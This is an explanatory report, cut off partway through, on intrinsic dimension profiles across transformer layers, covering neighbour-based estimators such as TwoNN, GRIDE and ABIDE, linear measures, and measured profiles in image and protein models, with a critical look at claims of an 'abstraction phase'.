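# Intrinsic dimension across transformer layers as evidence for phases of processing

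## What an intrinsic dimension profile is and what it is said to show

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models and many models of images and proteins. It turns each piece of its input into a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers. An intrinsic dimension profile is a curve showing, for each layer, an estimate of how many numbers are needed to locate an input's list among those of similar inputs. The estimate is usually a few dozen or less, although the lists have hundreds or thousands of entries. In many trained models it rises in the early or middle layers, peaks and then falls.

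Some researchers think the peak marks a stage at which the model stops handling the surface of its input, such as which words it contains, and forms a representation of grammar and meaning. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) named this stage the "abstraction phase" in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, which examined five language models. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, worked mainly on proteins and images and found the richest content after the peak, where the estimate is low. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, so a rising curve must reflect something else.

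### From a stack of layers to a cloud of points

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a text, amino acids in a protein, and coloured pixels in some image models. Each token receives a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Every layer then adds two more vectors to it, one from attention, which draws in information from other tokens, and one from a small feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Addition doesn't change the vector's length, which is 4,096 entries at each of the 32 layers in the models that Cheng and colleagues used. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden representation at that layer. Models differ in their number of layers, so researchers often plot results against relative depth, the layer number divided by the total.

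A vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 axes. If one runs ten thousand inputs through the model and records one vector per input at each layer, every layer yields a cloud of ten thousand points. The inputs are the same at every layer, but their arrangement changes, in particular which inputs lie close together. The profile is computed from the distances between points within each cloud.

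An input has many tokens, so researchers must choose what counts as a point. Cheng and colleagues kept only the vector of the last token in each sequence, which gives a last-token cloud. In their models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last vector can reflect the whole sequence. The model also uses that vector to predict the next token. Each of their clouds represented 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens in an input, which gives a mean-pooled cloud. Averaging makes it possible to measure distances between proteins of different lengths. For images, it also kept the computation manageable, because the unpooled representation of one image has 524,288 numbers.

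In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) analyzed one prompt at a time and treated each token as a point. A text of 1,024 tokens therefore gives a within-prompt cloud of 1,024 points and has its own profile.

A within-prompt cloud describes how the parts of one text relate to each other, whereas a last-token or mean-pooled cloud describes how a collection of inputs spreads out. Viswanathan and colleagues give typical values on the order of 40 for last-token clouds and 10 for within-prompt clouds. They also note that shuffling the words of the text lowers the estimate for last-token clouds and raises it for within-prompt clouds. Their explanation is that the tokens of one coherent text share a lot of meaning, which keeps the cloud low-dimensional until shuffling destroys that shared meaning,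 while the last tokens of unrelated texts share little to begin with.

The choice of inputs affects the measured dimension even when the type of cloud is fixed. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, compared last-token clouds of nouns and of prepositions in the language model Qwen3-8B. Nouns had the higher dimension at nearly every layer, but the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. When each class had 25 different words with 400 occurrences each, the order reversed. A statement such as "layer 12 has dimension 30" is therefore incomplete without a description of the points.

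### What the dimension counts

Locating a dot on a rolled-up sheet of paper in a room takes three coordinates. Once the sheet is unrolled, two are enough, the dot's distances from the left and bottom edges. The sheet therefore has an intrinsic dimension (ID) of two, even when it is rolled up in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians call a shape like this, which looks flat up close even if it bends as a whole, a manifold. The manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that real data such as images and text lie on or near manifolds with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. Valeriani and colleagues define the ID of a dataset as the smallest number of coordinates that specify a data point approximately without loss of information.

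The intrinsic dimension (ID) of a cloud of points can be estimated from how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. If points lie evenly along a thread, doubling the distance $r$ from one of them doubles the number of points within that distance. On a sheet the number goes up fourfold, and in a solid block eightfold. In general the count grows as $r^d$, where $d$ is the ID, and the usual methods estimate $d$ from the distances between each point and its near neighbours. Schulte and Rügamer use the strict version of this idea, the pointwise dimension, which is the growth rate in the limit as $r$ shrinks to zero.

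A sample of ten thousand points cannot reach that limit, because it contains no arbitrarily small distances. Every estimate is therefore made at some finite distance, and the result can depend on that distance. At distances smaller than the thickness of the paper, the scroll is a three-dimensional mass of fibres. At distances larger than the gaps between its turns, a neighbourhood includes several turns and looks three-dimensional again. The scroll looks two-dimensional only at distances in between. Cheng and colleagues warn that, in data, noise tends to hide the manifold at small scales and curvature can distort the estimate at large ones. They looked for a range of scales over which the estimate hardly changed.

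The data may also lie on several separate manifolds. Schulte and Rügamer discuss this possibility for images, where each class of object may have its own manifold and dimension. A single number for a whole layer then summarises manifolds that may differ in dimension.

### Vector length, linear dimension and the dimension of a training problem

ID is distinct from vector length, the number of entries in each vector. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak ID of about 19 to 22 in each of six models with vectors of 768 to 2,048 entries, or 1 to 3% of the vector length. Vector length also cannot explain why ID rises and falls within a language model, since the length is the same at every layer.

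ID also differs from linear dimension, which is the number of straight directions over which the variance of a cloud of points spreads. Linear dimension is usually found with principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks the directions by how much of the variance each one carries. The scroll has an ID of two but a linear dimension of three, because the rolled sheet extends along all three axes. In language models the gap is much larger. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured both quantities in the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The number of directions needed for 99% of the variance was on the order of a thousand and grew in proportion to the vector length, while the ID stayed on the order of ten regardless of length. A wider model therefore spreads the same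 sentences over more straight directions without needing more coordinates to describe them locally.

Some papers also use "intrinsic dimension" for linear measures. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) uses it for a local linear measure, the number of principal components that explain 95% of the variance among a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) applies a PCA-based measure to the feed-forward parts of six models and reports that the profile of their outputs is highest in the middle layers. That resembles the ID profiles discussed here, but a peak in a linear measure does not replicate one found using neighbour distances. The two kinds of measure can diverge, as Lee and colleagues found when they varied model size.

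"Intrinsic dimension" can also describe a learning task rather than a cloud of representations. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) use it for the number of adjustable parameters a network needs to learn a task. Their toy problem has 1,000 parameters and ten constraints, which require the first hundred parameters to sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on. The solutions fill a space of 990 dimensions, and the intrinsic dimension is the remaining ten. For real networks, they trained within a random low-dimensional slice of the parameter space and added dimensions until performance reached 90% of normal. A network with 199,210 parameters that classifies handwritten digits needed about 750 dimensions.

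*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a particular task. Training about 200 parameters was enough for the language model RoBERTa-Large to reach 90% of its full performance at recognising paraphrases. Intrinsic dimension is still used in this sense, and *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) cautions that the measured value depends on the chosen tolerance and the training algorithm. The value describes a model together with a task, and a low value does not indicate the shape of the cloud at any layer.

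### The claim in four steps

An ID profile is the curve of the cloud's estimated ID across all layers. An ID peak is a stretch of layers around a maximum of that curve. Cheng and colleagues end the peak at the nearest inflection point after the maximum and begin it where the rising curve passes roughly the same height. A plateau is a low, level stretch after the peak, and a valley is a local minimum. Later studies have repeatedly found peaks in the middle layers of language models. For instance, *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) describes the curve as hunchbacked, and *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026) finds another peak near the end in some models.

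Cheng and colleagues conclude from such curves and accompanying tests that a "central high-dimensionality phase underlies core linguistic processing" in many common models. This conclusion combines four claims of unequal strength, none of which implies the next: that the estimated ID has a peak, that training produces the peak, that the layers at the peak do a distinct kind of processing, and that this processing is abstraction, the conversion of surface features into syntactic and semantic ones.

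The peak is established only if it recurs in fresh samples, in other models, with other estimators and at other neighbourhood scales. A peak that appears at a single scale would probably reflect the estimator more than the model. Even a peak that passes all these tests is a property of the estimate. If Schulte and Rügamer are right, the underlying manifold gains no dimensions at the layers where the estimate rises, so something in the arrangement of the points has to explain the rise.

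Controls can test whether training produces the peak. An untrained copy of the same network, with random weights, shows what the architecture does by itself, and copies saved during training show when the profile takes shape. Shuffled text keeps word frequencies but destroys grammar and sense, so it tests whether the peak depends on coherent text. A peak that needs both training and coherent text must depend on structure the model has learned, but that structure need not amount to abstraction. A language model must learn to tell contexts apart to predict the next token, and Schulte and Rügamer suggest that it may do this by moving last-token representations into different regions of the space.

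Evidence of distinct processing requires some measurement other than ID that changes at the same layers, such as which inputs are nearest neighbours. The word "phase" also implies a boundary, which a quantity that changes steadily from the first layer to the last would not mark. Two changes at the same depth are fairly weak evidence, because a lot changes in the middle of a network. Models whose ID peaks unusually late are more informative, because if the other change also comes late in them, middle depth cannot be the whole explanation. Interventions, such as removing the layers at the peak or limiting the dimension of their representations, would provide better evidence. Cheng and colleagues left these to future work, and without them the high dimension could be a by-product of the processing rather than something the model needs.

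The standard tool for measuring abstraction is a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property of the input from the hidden representations at one layer. Cheng and colleagues tested two kinds of surface property, the length of a sentence and the presence of particular words. Their more abstract tasks were to detect whether a sentence is well formed, whether it is coherent, and whether it presents two events or states in a plausible order. If the claim is right, surface properties should become harder to recover at the peak, and abstract ones easier. A successful probe shows that the information is available at a layer, but not that the model uses it.

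What counts as abstract also depends on the data. For proteins, Valeriani and colleagues used remote homology, which links proteins with a common ancestor and similar structure but very different sequences. For images, they used the class of the pictured object. Agreement between these cases and language would support a claim about content far from the surface of the input, which is less specific than a claim about syntax and semantics.

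Later papers do not always separate the steps. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), a study of brain responses, treats it as established that ID peaks signal the onset of abstract linguistic information, and builds on that claim.

### At the peak or after it

Valeriani and colleagues say that the model first expands the data into many dimensions, then compresses them into a low-dimensional representation, and finally decodes this representation to reconstruct the required detail. In their interpretation, abstract content emerges gradually as the ID falls and is most pronounced in the valley or plateau. Cheng and colleagues explicitly disagree, arguing that semantic processing in language models first takes place at the ID peak. They regard the earlier evidence on language, which came from a brief look at a single model, as preliminary.

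Valeriani and colleagues averaged over each input's tokens and measured how often its nearest neighbours share its label, whereas Cheng and colleagues used the last token and trained classifiers. A classifier can succeed if the relevant information lies along a few directions, even when other differences between the inputs dominate the distances, but a neighbour test succeeds only when the abstract property largely determines which inputs are close. The same property could therefore become recoverable by a classifier at the ID peak and largely determine the nearest neighbours only later, as the ID falls.

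That would reconcile much of the evidence, but not the advice drawn from it about which layer to use. Valeriani and colleagues propose using the valley of the ID profile to find the best layer for further tasks without labelled data, which makes the peak a poor choice. According to Cheng and colleagues, the layers at the peak are already good for such tasks.

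## How the dimension is estimated from distances between neighbours

Each point on an ID profile is a separate estimate, made from the cloud at one layer. The most direct method applies the growth law to the whole cloud. One counts the pairs of points closer together than $r$, for several values of $r$, and plots the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of $r$. If the count grows as $r^d$, the slope is $d$, but in practice the curve may have more than one straight stretch. Levina and Bickel (2004) proposed an estimator based on near neighbours in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* and compared it with this one. On 481 video frames of a rotating hand, the slope gave a dimension of 3.9 or 19.7, depending on which stretch they used, while their estimator gave 3.1.

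### TwoNN

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduces TwoNN, an estimator that uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and its second nearest, $r_2$.

Suppose that the points around a given point are scattered evenly, and draw a ball around it that just reaches the second neighbour. Exactly one other point lies inside, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The chance that it lies within some smaller distance $s$ of the centre is therefore the share of the ball's volume within $s$, which is $(s/r_2)^d$. Now let $\mu = r_2/r_1$. This ratio exceeds a value $m$ exactly when $r_1$ is smaller than $r_2/m$, and the chance of that is $m^{-d}$. The share of points whose ratio is at most $\mu$ should then be

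$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}, \qquad \mu \ge 1.$$

This is a Pareto distribution with shape parameter $d$. Facco and colleagues prove the same law from the volume of the ball out to the first neighbour and the volume of the shell between the first and the second. Both volumes depend on the local density of points, but the density cancels in their ratio, so the law for $\mu$ depends on the dimension but not on the density.

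According to this law, half of the ratios lie below $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten and 1.02 in forty. Ratios closer to 1 therefore indicate a higher dimension. This is because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is close to its surface, so the nearest neighbour is almost as far away as the second nearest.

### Two ways of fitting the dimension

One way to obtain $d$ from a set of measured ratios is maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed ratios most probable. Differentiating $F$ gives the probability density $f(\mu) = d\,\mu^{-d-1}$. For $n$ independent ratios, the logarithm of their joint density is $n\ln d - (d+1)\sum \ln\mu_i$, which is largest when

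$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \mu_i}.$$

Suppose five points have the ratios 1.02, 1.05, 1.08, 1.15 and 1.30. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.020, 0.049, 0.077, 0.140 and 0.262, which sum to 0.548, so the estimate is $5/0.548$, or about 9.1. Replacing each ratio with its square root, which is closer to 1, would halve the logarithms and double the estimate to 18.3.

In *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022) replace $n$ with $n-1$, which removes a bias that matters in small samples. Here it lowers the estimate from 9.1 to 7.3. With only five ratios, the estimate is still very imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval from their formula runs from about 3 to 19. With 10,000 independent ratios, the interval would extend about 2% either side of the estimate.

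The other way to estimate $d$ is to fit a straight line. Rearranging the law gives $-\ln(1-F(\mu)) = d\,\ln\mu$, so a plot of the left side against $\ln\mu$ should be a line through the origin with slope $d$. One sorts the $n$ ratios, assigns the value $i/n$ to $F$ at the $i$-th smallest, and fits a line through the origin. The fit leaves out the largest ratio, because there $F = 1$ and the logarithm is infinite. For the five ratios above, the remaining four points give a slope of 11.5. The gap between 9.1 and 11.5 comes from the tiny sample, since both estimates approach the same value as the number of ratios following the law grows.

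Facco and colleagues also discard the top 10% of ratios, because a few isolated points with a very distant second neighbour can change the slope of the fitted line. They tested the cut on 2,500 points in 20 dimensions with a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces many such outliers. The estimate was 6.05 without the cut and 22.16 with it. On points spread evenly through a 14-dimensional cube, the cut made little difference, with estimates of 14.09 and 13.91. Two papers that both report "TwoNN" may therefore differ in how they fit the ratios and which ones they keep.

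Multiplying all distances by a constant changes neither result, because the constant cancels in $r_2/r_1$. A layer that only tripled the length of every vector would therefore leave the estimate unchanged. Stretching the cloud in some directions and not others can change the estimate, because it alters the relative distances and which points are neighbours.

### What the law assumes about density

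The derivation requires the density of points to be roughly constant around each point, but only out to its second-nearest neighbour. The density can still vary across the cloud. More data make the condition easier to meet, because neighbours are then closer together and the region around each point is smaller.

Adding more points helps very slowly when the dimension is high. By the growth law, halving the distance to the second neighbour takes $2^d$ times as many points, or about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions and a billion in thirty. No realistic sample is dense at the dimensions reported for some last-token clouds. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, advise treating estimates as lower bounds in such cases. Levina and Bickel found that all three estimators they compared gave values that were too low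 for high-dimensional spheres. High values on an ID profile are therefore less trustworthy as absolute numbers than low ones, and the true dimension at a peak could be higher than the curve shows.

The likelihood also treats the ratios as independent, although two nearby points can share a neighbour or be each other's nearest neighbour. This probably caused the small but consistent bias in TwoNN that Denti and colleagues found in simulations with evenly scattered points. It is a minor problem compared with uneven density.

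### Using more than two neighbours

The estimator of Levina and Bickel uses the distances from a point $x$ to all of its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\hat d_k(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \ln\frac{r_k}{r_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

The reasoning resembles that for TwoNN. Given the distance $r_k$, the other $k-1$ neighbours are scattered evenly through the ball of that radius, which makes the average of $\ln(r_k/r_j)$ equal to $1/d$, so inverting the average recovers $d$. The formal derivation treats the points as a Poisson process, the standard model of random scatter, in which the expected number of points in a region equals the density times the volume. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) explains that the density enters the likelihood as a nuisance parameter, an unknown that has to be fitted alongside the dimension even though its value is not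 of interest.

With $k=2$ the formula reduces to $1/\ln\mu$, the TwoNN estimate for a single point. The two methods differ in how they combine points. Levina and Bickel average the single-point estimates, whereas TwoNN averages the logarithms and then takes the reciprocal of the mean. For the five ratios above, averaging the single-point estimates gives 19.0 instead of 9.1, because the ratio of 1.02 alone gives an estimate of about 50. The difference shrinks as $k$ increases, because each point's estimate varies less, and Levina and Bickel averaged over values of $k$ from 10 to 20. Readers therefore can't tell how a "maximum likelihood" estimate was computed unless the paper also reports $k$ and the method of averaging.

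GRIDE, the estimator that Denti and colleagues introduced, returns to a single ratio per point but takes it from more distant neighbours. The usual choice is $\mu = r_{2k}/r_k$, the distance to the $2k$-th neighbour divided by the distance to the $k$-th. If the density is constant out to the $2k$-th neighbour, this ratio has the probability density

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\;\mu^{(2k-1)d+1}}, \qquad \mu > 1,$$

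where $B(k,k) = \frac{((k-1)!)^2}{(2k-1)!}$ is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1.

The formula follows from the ball argument used for TwoNN. A ball that just reaches the $2k$-th neighbour has $2k-1$ other points inside. A smaller ball with the same centre that just reaches one of these points fills a fraction of the full ball's volume, and this fraction is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the $k$-th neighbour the fraction is $\mu^{-d}$, which is the median of the $2k-1$ fractions. This median follows a beta distribution with both parameters equal to $k$, and rewriting that distribution in terms of $\mu$ gives the density above.

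Setting $k=1$ gives TwoNN. The factor $(\mu^d-1)^0$ is 1, $B(1,1)$ is 1, and the exponent in the denominator is $d+1$, which leaves $d\,\mu^{-d-1}$. For larger $k$, the maximum-likelihood $d$ has no simple formula and is found numerically. GRIDE also works with other pairs of neighbours, but Denti and colleagues recommend that one neighbour's rank be twice the other's. In their simulations with noisy data, the estimate settled near the true dimension at shorter distances with this ratio than with ratios of 20 or 50.

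For $k$ above 1, GRIDE makes a stronger assumption than TwoNN, because the density must be constant over a ball that reaches the $2k$-th neighbour and not just the second. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), one of the studies that apply GRIDE to language models, incorrectly describes it as relaxing TwoNN's assumption of uniform density. GRIDE's advantage is that it is less sensitive to noise.

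### Noise, curvature and the search for a plateau

Noise inflates the estimate at small distances, much as the thickness of the paper does for the scroll. Facco and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated molecule. Its $N$ atoms can in principle move in $3N$ directions, and infinitely many samples would reveal all of them. But most of these directions are so stiff that the molecule barely moves along them. The useful dimension is the number of "soft" directions, in which the molecule moves appreciably.

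At large distances, curvature distorts the estimate and the density is less likely to be constant across the neighbourhood. The estimate can then be too high or too low. Folds can make a cloud of points look higher-dimensional than it is. Levina and Bickel found that estimates for Gaussian clouds, whose density decreases away from the centre, were too low at large $k$.

Scale analysis repeats the estimate over a range of distances and looks for a plateau, a range over which the result hardly changes. (A plateau in this sense lies along the scale axis at a single layer, unlike the plateau of an ID profile, which extends over several layers.)

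TwoNN always uses each point's first two neighbours, so the only way to estimate the dimension over larger distances is to discard points at random, which leaves the remaining ones further apart. Facco and colleagues did this with 50,000 points on a plane, with slight noise added in 20 further directions. Subsets of about 1,000 points gave the correct value of 2. Larger subsets gave higher values because neighbours were close enough for the noise to affect the estimate. In extremely small subsets, the estimate fell towards 1, since two points always lie on a line.

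The method also worked on real images. For 1,032 handwritten twos of 784 pixels each, the estimated dimension plateaued at 13.4 between 300 and 500 images and was higher for the full set. For pictures of an artificial face generated by varying the lighting and two angles of view, the plateau was at 3.5, close to 3, the number of controls. Levina and Bickel got 4.3 for pictures from the same collection. They considered a value of about 4 reasonable because the data are flat pictures of a three-dimensional head.

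With GRIDE, you can keep every point and raise $k$ instead. Denti and colleagues compared the two approaches on 5,000 points along a spiral in three-dimensional space, with noise added to all three coordinates. One number gives the position along the spiral, so the correct dimension is 1.

| Method | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TwoNN, all 5,000 points | 2.991 | 2.910 to 3.075 |
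| TwoNN, 1,000 points | 2.990 | 2.811 to 3.182 |
| TwoNN, 50 points | 3.541 | 2.682 to 4.681 |
| TwoNN, 5 points | 1.706 | 0.692 to 4.368 |
| GRIDE, $k=2$ | 3.014 | 2.953 to 3.074 |
| GRIDE, $k=100$ | 2.699 | 2.688 to 2.710 |
| GRIDE, $k=250$ | 1.560 | 1.557 to 1.562 |
| GRIDE, $k=750$ | 0.997 | 0.996 to 0.998 |

Thinning the data enough to get past the noise left too few points for a usable estimate, while GRIDE gave the right answer using all the data. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, adds that a scale analysis with GRIDE takes about half the computing time of one with TwoNN.

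However, a narrow interval in the lower half of the table can still be far from the true value. At $k=100$, the interval is only 0.02 wide but misses by 1.7, because it reflects sampling uncertainty at the chosen scale and not whether that scale is right. At $k=750$, the interval is probably too narrow, because the likelihood treats the ratios as independent even though each neighbourhood contains 1,500 of the 5,000 points and must overlap heavily with others. The four GRIDE estimates also fall steadily without forming a plateau, so someone who did not know that the true dimension was 1 could not tell from them at which scale to stop.

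High dimension also makes it harder to test the estimate at different distances. If the count of neighbours grows as $r^d$, the distance to the $k$-th neighbour grows as $k^{1/d}$. Going from $k=1$ to $k=64$ multiplies the distance by eight in a two-dimensional cloud but only by 1.15 in a 30-dimensional one, and thinning the data to one point in 64 has the same effect. A flat curve over that range of $k$ is good evidence of a stable dimension in the two-dimensional cloud. In the 30-dimensional cloud it shows only that the estimate holds steady while the distance grows by 15%, and if the nearest neighbours lie within the noise, the 64th may well lie within it too. In an ID profile, a fixed $k$ therefore does not correspond to a fixed distance, and a given range of $k$ covers a narrower relative range of distances at the layers of an ID peak than at layers where the dimension is low.

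Researchers who profile language models commonly choose $k$ by looking for a plateau, as *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* did separately for each model and training checkpoint. This report later examines how much measured profiles depend on that choice.

### Letting the data choose the neighbourhood

A single neighbourhood size $k$ for the whole cloud may be too large where the density changes quickly and smaller than necessary where the density is even. Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2024), in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, therefore choose $k$ separately for each point. Their method, ABIDE, connects a dimension estimator and a test for constant density in a loop.

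The estimator counts points in two balls with the same centre. If the inner radius is a fraction $\tau$ of the outer one, each point in the outer ball has a probability of $\tau^d$ of lying in the inner one as well. With $k_{A,i}$ points in the inner ball around point $i$ and $k_{B,i}$ in the outer, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

$$\hat d = \frac{\ln\left(\sum_i k_{A,i} \,/\, \sum_i k_{B,i}\right)}{\ln \tau}.$$

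If balls of half the radius contain a quarter of the points, for instance, $\hat d$ is $\ln 0.25/\ln 0.5 = 2$.

The test decides how large the outer ball may be. For a candidate size $k$, it compares the volume $V$ of the ball that holds the $k$ nearest neighbours of point $i$ with the volume $V'$ of the corresponding ball around its $(k+1)$-th neighbour. Equal volumes mean equal density. The test statistic is

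$$D = 2k\,\ln\frac{(V+V')^2}{4VV'},$$

which is zero when the volumes agree and grows as they diverge. Di Noia and colleagues keep enlarging $k$ until $D$ reaches 6.635, the threshold for a 1% significance level. If one volume is twice the other, $D$ is 2.4 at $k=10$, so the neighbourhood may still grow, but 7.1 at $k=30$, which stops it.

Computing these volumes requires the dimension, which is the quantity being estimated. ABIDE therefore starts from the TwoNN estimate, uses it to choose a neighbourhood for each point, re-estimates the dimension with the two-ball formula, and repeats with the new estimate. Each round, it also resets $\tau$ so that the inner ball should hold about a fifth of the points, which minimises the variance of the estimate. Five rounds are usually enough.

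On 1,000 points scattered around a sine curve, TwoNN gave a dimension of about 2 because of the noise. The first round treated the cloud as a surface, and its neighbourhoods stayed small because the density dropped off at the edge of the noise. They were still large enough to lower the estimate to about 1.3. At that dimension the test allowed larger neighbourhoods along the curve, and further rounds brought the estimate close to 1.

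A harder test used 20,000 unevenly spread points on a twisted two-dimensional strip, with noise in 20 dimensions. Estimates made with a fixed radius did not plateau at the true dimension of 2. TwoNN gave an estimate of about 5, and ABIDE gave 2.35.

Di Noia and colleagues found no clear plateau in any of their three real datasets either. ABIDE lowered the TwoNN estimate from 10.43 to 8.05 for one set of handwritten digits, from 15.19 to 13.47 for the larger MNIST set of 70,000 digits, and from 6.78 to 5.55 for the shapes of a small folding protein. The neighbourhoods it selected averaged about 6.5 to 10 points. The strict threshold favours small neighbourhoods, but the result still suggests that the assumption behind GRIDE can fail well before $k$ reaches dozens or hundreds.

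ABIDE uses the largest neighbourhood in which the density is constant, instead of searching for a plateau. This rule makes the choice of scale reproducible but doesn't guarantee that the model fits. A separate goodness-of-fit test gave p-values of about $10^{-14}$ for the first set of digits and $10^{-55}$ for MNIST, so the observed counts clearly departed from the assumed distribution. Di Noia and colleagues recommend using such p-values only to compare estimates, because even small departures produce very low p-values in large samples. They also warn against using the method where the dimension varies across the data, as it might if each class of input had its own manifold.

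### How linear measures differ

Linear measures need neither neighbours nor a model of local density. They start from the covariance matrix of the whole cloud, whose eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. The PCA dimension is the number of directions needed to reach a chosen share of the total variance, such as 90% or 99%. The participation ratio avoids a threshold:

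$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If $m$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is $m$. If one eigenvalue dominates, the ratio is close to 1, however many small eigenvalues remain.

An experiment by Levina and Bickel shows how the participation ratio and the PCA dimension can differ from an estimate based on distances between neighbours. They drew points from a five-dimensional Gaussian distribution and raised the correlation between the coordinates, which stretches a round cloud into a long one. At a correlation of 0.5, one eigenvalue is 3 and the other four are 0.5 each. The participation ratio is then 2.5, the PCA dimension is 4 at a threshold of 90% and 5 at 99%, and the neighbour-based estimate stays near 5. The neighbour-based estimate fell only when the correlation was very close to 1. It then depended on the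 sample size, because a hundred points looked like a line but two thousand were dense enough to show the spread around it.

Curvature can make the participation ratio much larger than the intrinsic dimension. A curve that winds through fifty perpendicular directions has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its participation ratio can approach fifty. Levina and Bickel conclude that PCA on a whole dataset fails for curved manifolds, and that PCA on small neighbourhoods depends heavily on the choice of region and threshold.

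These differences can change the shape of a profile. For example, if a layer greatly amplifies one direction along which all inputs have components of varying size, the participation ratio can fall sharply while the neighbour-based dimension barely changes.

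## Profiles measured in image and protein models

The first systematic ID profiles come from convolutional networks, an older design for images in which each layer passes small filters over the previous layer's output. Unlike in a transformer, the vector length changes from layer to layer. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) applied TwoNN to 14 convolutional networks trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a labelled collection with about 1,000 classes. They estimated the ID separately for each of seven classes, using about 500 photographs per class, and averaged the results.

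In most of these networks the ID rose to between 100 and 120 at a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.4, then fell steadily to around ten at the output. The height of the peak is unreliable because 500 points are far too few to measure a hundred dimensions, and Ansuini and colleagues treat every value above about 20 as a lower bound. The shape of the curve is better supported. An untrained copy of one network, VGG-16, gave a nearly flat profile, probably because layers with random weights roughly preserve the distances between images. Growth in the number of activations per layer cannot explain the rise, since in the trained VGG-16 the ID kept increasing after that number had started to fall. PCA did not reveal the effect of training, as the number of directions needed for 90% of the variance followed much the same curve before and after training. At the last hidden layer that number was about 200,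 while the ID was 18.

Networks with a lower ID at the last hidden layer more often had the correct class among their five best guesses (correlation strength 0.94). On about 2,000 images from all classes, the ID ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to 25 in AlexNet. The 14 networks come from only three families, so something else the more accurate ones share may explain the correlation. An experiment with shuffled labels gives stronger evidence that the fall in ID over the final layers is related to learning. When a small network memorised random labels for images of handwritten digits, its ID grew in the later layers instead of falling.

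Other work on image classifiers has also found an ID near 20. In *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018) estimated the ID of a ResNet's 512-number image vectors at 19. They trained a second network to compress each vector to 19 numbers. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes dropped from 83.4% to 77.0%, so most of the information that distinguishes the classes fits into 19 coordinates.

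### Why the curve rises in the early layers

Ansuini and colleagues suggest that raw images differ mainly in features irrelevant to their class, such as overall brightness, and that the early layers remove these features. They tested this on the handwritten digits. A small network trained on the ordinary images showed no early rise in ID. They then brightened each image by a random amount, the same for all its pixels, and the estimated ID of the input dropped from about 13 to 3. A network trained on the altered images still classified about 98% of them correctly, but its ID profile rose before it fell.

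The random brightness added another way for the images to differ, so it cannot have removed ten dimensions from the data. But the brightness differences were so great that they largely determined which images were neighbours, and the cloud of data points looked almost like a line. Once the early layers reduced the effect of brightness, the other differences between the digits influenced the estimate again. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) makes the more general point that if one coordinate of a manifold is stretched far enough, the measured dimension becomes one, whatever the true dimension is. It treats a rise near the input as a counter-intuitive result of estimating from a finite set of points. In its own convolutional networks, trained on artificial data, the ID fell from layer to layer with no initial rise.

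An early peak in an image model may therefore mean that the model has discarded a dominant surface feature, which is a much simpler step towards abstraction than representing what the image shows.

### The profiles of ESM-2 and iGPT

Valeriani and colleagues applied this approach to transformers that learn without labels. The ESM-2 models learn from protein sequences by filling in hidden amino acids. The iGPT models learn from ImageNet pictures, shrunk to between 32 and 64 pixels a side, by predicting each pixel from the ones before it.

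The protein profiles use 25,299 sequences from the ProteinNet dataset, and the image profiles use 90,000 pictures, 300 from each of 300 classes. Mean pooling makes each protein or picture one point in the cloud. Valeriani and colleagues estimated the ID with TwoNN on random subsets and found that the estimate changed least when the subsets held between an eighth and half of the data. They therefore report estimates from a quarter of the data, or about 6,300 proteins and 22,500 pictures.

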